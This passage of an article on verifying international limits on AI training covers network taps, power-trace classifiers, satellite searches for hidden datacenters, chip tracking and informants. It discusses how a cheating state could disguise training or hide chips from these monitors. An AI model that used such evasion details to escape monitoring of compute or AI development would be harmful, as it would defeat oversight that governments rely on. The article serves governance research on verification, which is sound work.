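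The design is meant for sites with 100,000 chips or more. Checking sites this large is feasible because the number of checks needed does not depend on the amount of traffic. The arithmetic is the same as for Shavit's chip inspections. With 3,200 random checks, the Verifier has a 96% chance of catching a Prover that misreports one record in a thousand. If only one record in ten thousand is false, the chance drops to 27%, and the Verifier needs about 32,000 checks to bring it back to 96%.

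These checks cover only traffic that crosses the tap. Cankaya and colleagues place their device where the datacenter connects to the outside world, so a forbidden training run could still happen inside. The device is meant to keep the results from getting out, much as the inspectors at Votkinsk watched the factory gate. A model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek-R1, takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. If the Prover could leak no more than a kilobyte a second unnoticed, getting the model out would take 21 years. Guards would also have to make sure that nobody carried it out on a drive.

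The Verifier needs taps deeper inside the datacenter to see the training itself. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap on the internal network captures traffic at its own level and above but can miss traffic below it. For inference, a perimeter around a few hundred chips is enough, because each group can answer questions without the others. A training run may need a perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps on the very fast cables that carry results between its chips. Engineers do not yet know whether passive splitters will work reliably at those speeds. The approach is therefore closer to ready for inference than for training, although most of the proposed agreements would limit training first.

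### Pilots and a simpler traffic test

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, successors to the H100. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the pilot as work in progress and gives no detection rates, costs or results of attempts to defeat it. The firm has also prototyped physical taps, which is evidence that engineers can build some of the parts, but not that the complete system would catch cheating. A rack usually holds a few dozen chips, so even a successful pilot would not show how the system performs across thousands of racks.

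The startup Lucid Computing is running a more demanding test on racks of H100 servers, according to Amodo. A government-funded red team, whose task is to defeat the monitoring, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

A much simpler method measures only how much data passes between machines. In large-scale training, copies of the model on different machines must keep sharing their updates, while in inference each copy can work alone. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compared the two on four A100 chips in two machines. Training sent about a gigabyte a second between the machines, roughly 100,000 times as much as inference, which sent about 10 kilobytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second let inference continue but made training impractically slow. The monitoring software also flagged the one attempt at disguise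 that they tested. But it ran on the Prover's own machines, and they acknowledge that an owner could easily falsify its reports.

### Recognizing training by its use of power

Power measurements could reveal work that the Prover didn't declare. Inference only runs the model forward, whereas each training step also works backward through it and then updates the weights. This last part depends mainly on memory speed, so the chip's power use dips during the update.

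Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for such differences in readings that Nvidia chips already provide. They recorded power, temperature, memory use and other signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training runs. It was still more than 90% accurate when trained on one type of datacenter chip and tested on another. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. These results also assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings. A state that controls its own machines could do so unless the chips had special protection, and relying on that protection would again require trusting the chip.

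An external sensor avoids this. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and took readings 10 million times a second. They collected 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. It did almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, so a cheaper instrument might be enough. Deliberate disguise made some training harder to recognize, but an improved classifier with an additional detection rule caught at least 98% of it.

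Both classifiers learned from examples of forbidden work, and a cheating state might find a disguise that those examples didn't include. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a detector to recognize the declared work and flag everything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. It also found all 188 short episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

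That approach depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. Some faulty recordings made the detector raise constant alarms, so the Verifier could at least tell that something was wrong, but others made it miss hidden training without raising any alarm. The Verifier would therefore need to supervise the recording closely and test the detector regularly with known training. The model in these experiments had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models.

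### From one chip to a whole datacenter

A meter on a large site's power supply would be far easier to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it recognized at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. Against the most effective disguise, the detector caught 87% of runs within a day, but it would have missed nearly all the others however long it monitored them.

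The main weakness is the simulated data. Published measurements support the training part of the model, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real power traces. Facility-scale measurements are proprietary, and a planned test on many real chips has not yet been done. Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of requests, may also have a regular rhythm, and permitted training runs produce the same kind of rhythm as forbidden ones.

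Scale should help the Verifier in one respect, because the power swings of chips working in step add up, while independent fluctuations partly cancel out. If 100,000 chips train together, the signal is 100,000 times that of one chip, but the independent noise is only about 316 times as large. The rhythm in a building's power supply could therefore be much clearer than tests on one chip suggest.

False alarms are harder to manage at that scale. If 100,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's test, the Verifier would receive about 11,000 an hour. It could ignore isolated alarms, because a run of 10^25 FLOP occupies thousands of chips for weeks. That would work if the errors were independent, but a software update installed across the site could set off the same false alarm on every chip.

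The detection rates are also weak evidence of how well power monitoring would work against a determined state. The researchers tested disguises that they had thought of, while a state could practice in secret on copies of the monitoring equipment and use only a method that worked. Disguise slowed training by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments, and the most effective method in the simulations required 93% more computation in a small training test. That overhead might deter a company, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage could well accept it. The experiments are a good reason to install power meters as one of several layers of verification, but they do not justify relying on a 97% or 99% detection rate at a real site.

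### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

All these detectors work best when training and inference are separate, but reinforcement learning combines them. A model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that limits on traffic between machines may not work against this kind of training, and they leave the question for later research. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included reinforcement learning in their single-chip experiments.

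Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 80% of it to generate attempts. A monitor that counted only what it recognized as training would record 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below a limit of 10^25. The agreement would have to state that generation counts toward the total, and the Verifier would need a way to connect the generation to the run. Taps could help because chips generating data for reinforcement learning repeatedly need updated weights, and those transfers would cross the tap. Chips serving customers can load a model once and keep using it. Recomputation could then show which model produced the attempts.

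Counting all computation, whatever its purpose, would avoid the distinction but make the limit unworkable. At 40% utilization, a site with 100,000 H100s performs 10^25 FLOP in about three days, even if it is used only to answer customers' questions.

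## Finding undeclared datacenters: satellites, chip counts and informants

Network taps and power meters work only where the Verifier can install them. Suppose a state declares 500,000 chips and passes every check on them, while another 30,000 H100s run in a building it never reported. At 40% utilization, the hidden chips would finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about ten days, and monitoring the declared sites would not detect it.

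Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that owners have already hidden. They expect the first two to stay manageable even under a low compute threshold because, as a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site and governments can halt production at the few factories that make AI chips. There is no such last resort for a site that nobody knows about. Yet the eight sets of proposals they compared focus more on monitored sites than on finding hidden ones.

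### What shows from outside

A large datacenter uses a lot of electricity and must get rid of nearly all of it as heat. Its power and cooling equipment is often visible in commercial satellite images, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists. At 50 centimeters per pixel, an analyst can pick out substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with large round fans on top. An analyst can tell a warehouse of the same size from a datacenter by the trucks and loading bays around its edges.

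Epoch AI estimates a datacenter's size by counting its cooling units, estimating how much heat they can remove, and calculating from that how much power the site could use. For Colossus, an xAI datacenter in Memphis with about 200,000 chips, this gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300 megawatts. An estimate this imprecise can show that a site is very large, but not whether it holds the number of chips its owner declared.

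Aerial and satellite images have already shown datacenters that didn't match their permits or their developers' announcements. xAI's Colossus had permits for 15 gas turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. In the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of its Ajman datacenter were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Construction is the best time to watch a site, because it changes from month to month and the foundations may show where the racks will go.

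In both cases, the analysts knew where to look. FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown datacenters, since even very large halls can look like other industrial buildings. Epoch AI's researchers build their catalog of large datacenters by finding candidates in public documents and earlier research, then confirming the details with permits, company papers and satellite images. The cataloged sites hold about 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a broader search would find more, but a state hiding a datacenter would not publish a building permit for it.

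### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize datacenters in satellite images. It recognized every datacenter above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

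Four small sites are very little evidence. They don't show whether datacenters between 3.2 and 10 megawatts can be found. Success with known datacenters also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program would flag if it searched a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the limit is based on a single analysis. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

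Cooling is another reason to expect a limit near that size. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, and smaller datacenters use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and offices. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building would stand out.

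The table combines these signs with the time each site would need, at 40% utilization, to reach the limits in the draft agreements.

| Hidden H100s | Typical cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
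| 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | The same, on a much larger scale | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A site just too small for satellites to find would need about eight years to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a month to exceed 10^25, and three days to exceed the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Even 1,000 chips in a building that looks like a small hospital could do a run above that lowest limit in a month.

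Electricity records have a similar weakness. A datacenter draws power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. A hidden site drawing 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. A site that generated its own power would not show up in the records.

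All these limits assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide, and they say that concealment needs much more study. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that underwater sites are a less likely way to cheat than underground or disguised ones on land, but that some risk remains. Training spread over many small sites could also evade rules based on site size, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). That paper recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and registration rules that also count chip memory.

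### Counting chips instead of buildings

A hidden datacenter needs chips, and sales records may show that some are missing even if satellites can't find the building. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

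The bound could be too high or too low. Missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, so the largest hidden cluster should be much smaller than a million chips. But ownership records don't show where chips are, so a government that controlled a company could quietly move some of the company's chips without changing the records.

Chips in China are especially hard to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered, and tries to narrow the range by adding up every known source of chips and by working out how many the country's AI models would need. In 2025, Bloomberg reporters found plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in western China by reading public investment approvals, tenders and company filings, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. People familiar with US government investigations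 told Bloomberg that they had not known about the projects in Xinjiang and doubted that smugglers could supply so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Companies had put these plans on file, so the episode is better evidence of gaps in official knowledge than of reporters' ability to investigate a secret site.

Tracking new chips from the factory, as in Shavit's directory, would limit a cheating state to the chips it had hidden before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC dominates advanced processor production, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a secret factory for leading AI chips is impossible today, because it would be too large and complex to hide.

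A hidden stock of chips that cannot grow matters less as the world's total increases, but the chips wear out slowly. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year and could keep exceeding a fixed FLOP limit for a long time.

### Checking where chips are

Chips can also go missing after they reach their first owner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways for the United States to check that exported chips stay where they should, and suggests the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

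One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a message. A server in a known place contacts the chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version for its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

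The method can fail if a cheater takes over one of the servers or uses unusually fast connections to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. It also works only when the chip is switched on and connected to a network. A chip in a secret datacenter would not reply, so the Verifier would learn that it might be missing but not where to look.

Another option is to pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby embassy within a day or two. If an owner had diverted 1% of its chips, 300 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip. Embassy staff would have to check that each chip was genuine. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, inspectors saw non-working replicas of the missing servers with the right labels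 and serial numbers.

These checks would cover American chips abroad. An agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover each country's chips at home, including those made by Chinese companies, and each government would want proof that the other was enforcing the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten leave that problem out of their analysis.

### Informants and intelligence

People may reveal a site that satellites and chip records miss. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people under strict secrecy. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that the project's official history counted over 1,500 leaks. The American public learned of the bomb only after its use, but Soviet spies had known about the project for years. A Soviet physicist had also suspected secret work when American scientists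 stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A secret AI project would need researchers too, and several proposals would have the Verifier track where leading researchers work.

A datacenter needs far fewer people than the Manhattan Project did, and a government can choose loyal staff and threaten informants. Smaller sites are harder to find by satellite and also less likely to produce informants, because fewer people know about them. Intercepted communications may not help much, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and a careful operator could cut the site off from outside networks. Vibration and noise sensors could help confirm the purpose of an underground site, but only if someone already suspected the site and could put the sensors nearby.

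### Falling thresholds

Better training methods make all these searches harder. If they improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in about two years 1,000 H100s will be able to do what takes 10,000 today, and in a little over four years 100 will be enough. The compute threshold would have to fall just as fast, and the Verifier would soon be looking for sites that satellites can't distinguish from ordinary buildings.

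Newer chips add to the problem because they fit the same amount of computation into a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow the trend, but do not estimate how much time the restrictions would gain.

### How much a covert project could achieve

The most optimistic estimates come from the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan relies on joint control of new chips, a search for existing ones, and inspectors in each other's datacenters.

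Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large datacenters that states could declare. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that the team expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by finding very large sites and following sales records. Nobody has carried out such a search, but Epoch AI's 15% doesn't contradict the estimate, because its researchers had only public sources and looked only for large sites.

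Even if the estimate is right, the remaining 1.5% of today's chips would be about 300,000. If each matched an H100 and they all worked together at 40% utilization, they would perform 10^25 FLOP in about a day. The plan could therefore meet its own goal and still be unable to enforce most of the FLOP limits in the draft treaties.

The AI Futures Project aims instead to keep any covert project too far behind to matter. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team wrote that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal AI systems for its research, because monitors would watch how people used them. The team estimates around a 10% chance that a covert project could build AI better than top human experts before 2040, and about a 50% chance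 that the agreement itself will collapse or seriously weaken by then.

These figures are the team's best guesses, and they depend on slow progress in algorithms. A critic in the same discussion asked what would happen if the covert project found a design closer to the human brain that needed far less computation. The reply was that such leaps have been rare and that people have long tried to copy the brain without success. That argument is reasonable for the past but weaker for a period in which AI systems do much of the research. Astral Codex Ten accepts that no such agreement could be verified once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could then hide a few scattered supercomputers.

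Another critic raised the same danger in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, and called for restrictions on publishing AI research. Kokotajlo replied that the plan is already meant to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories while the results stayed secret, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could then run it in a hidden datacenter.
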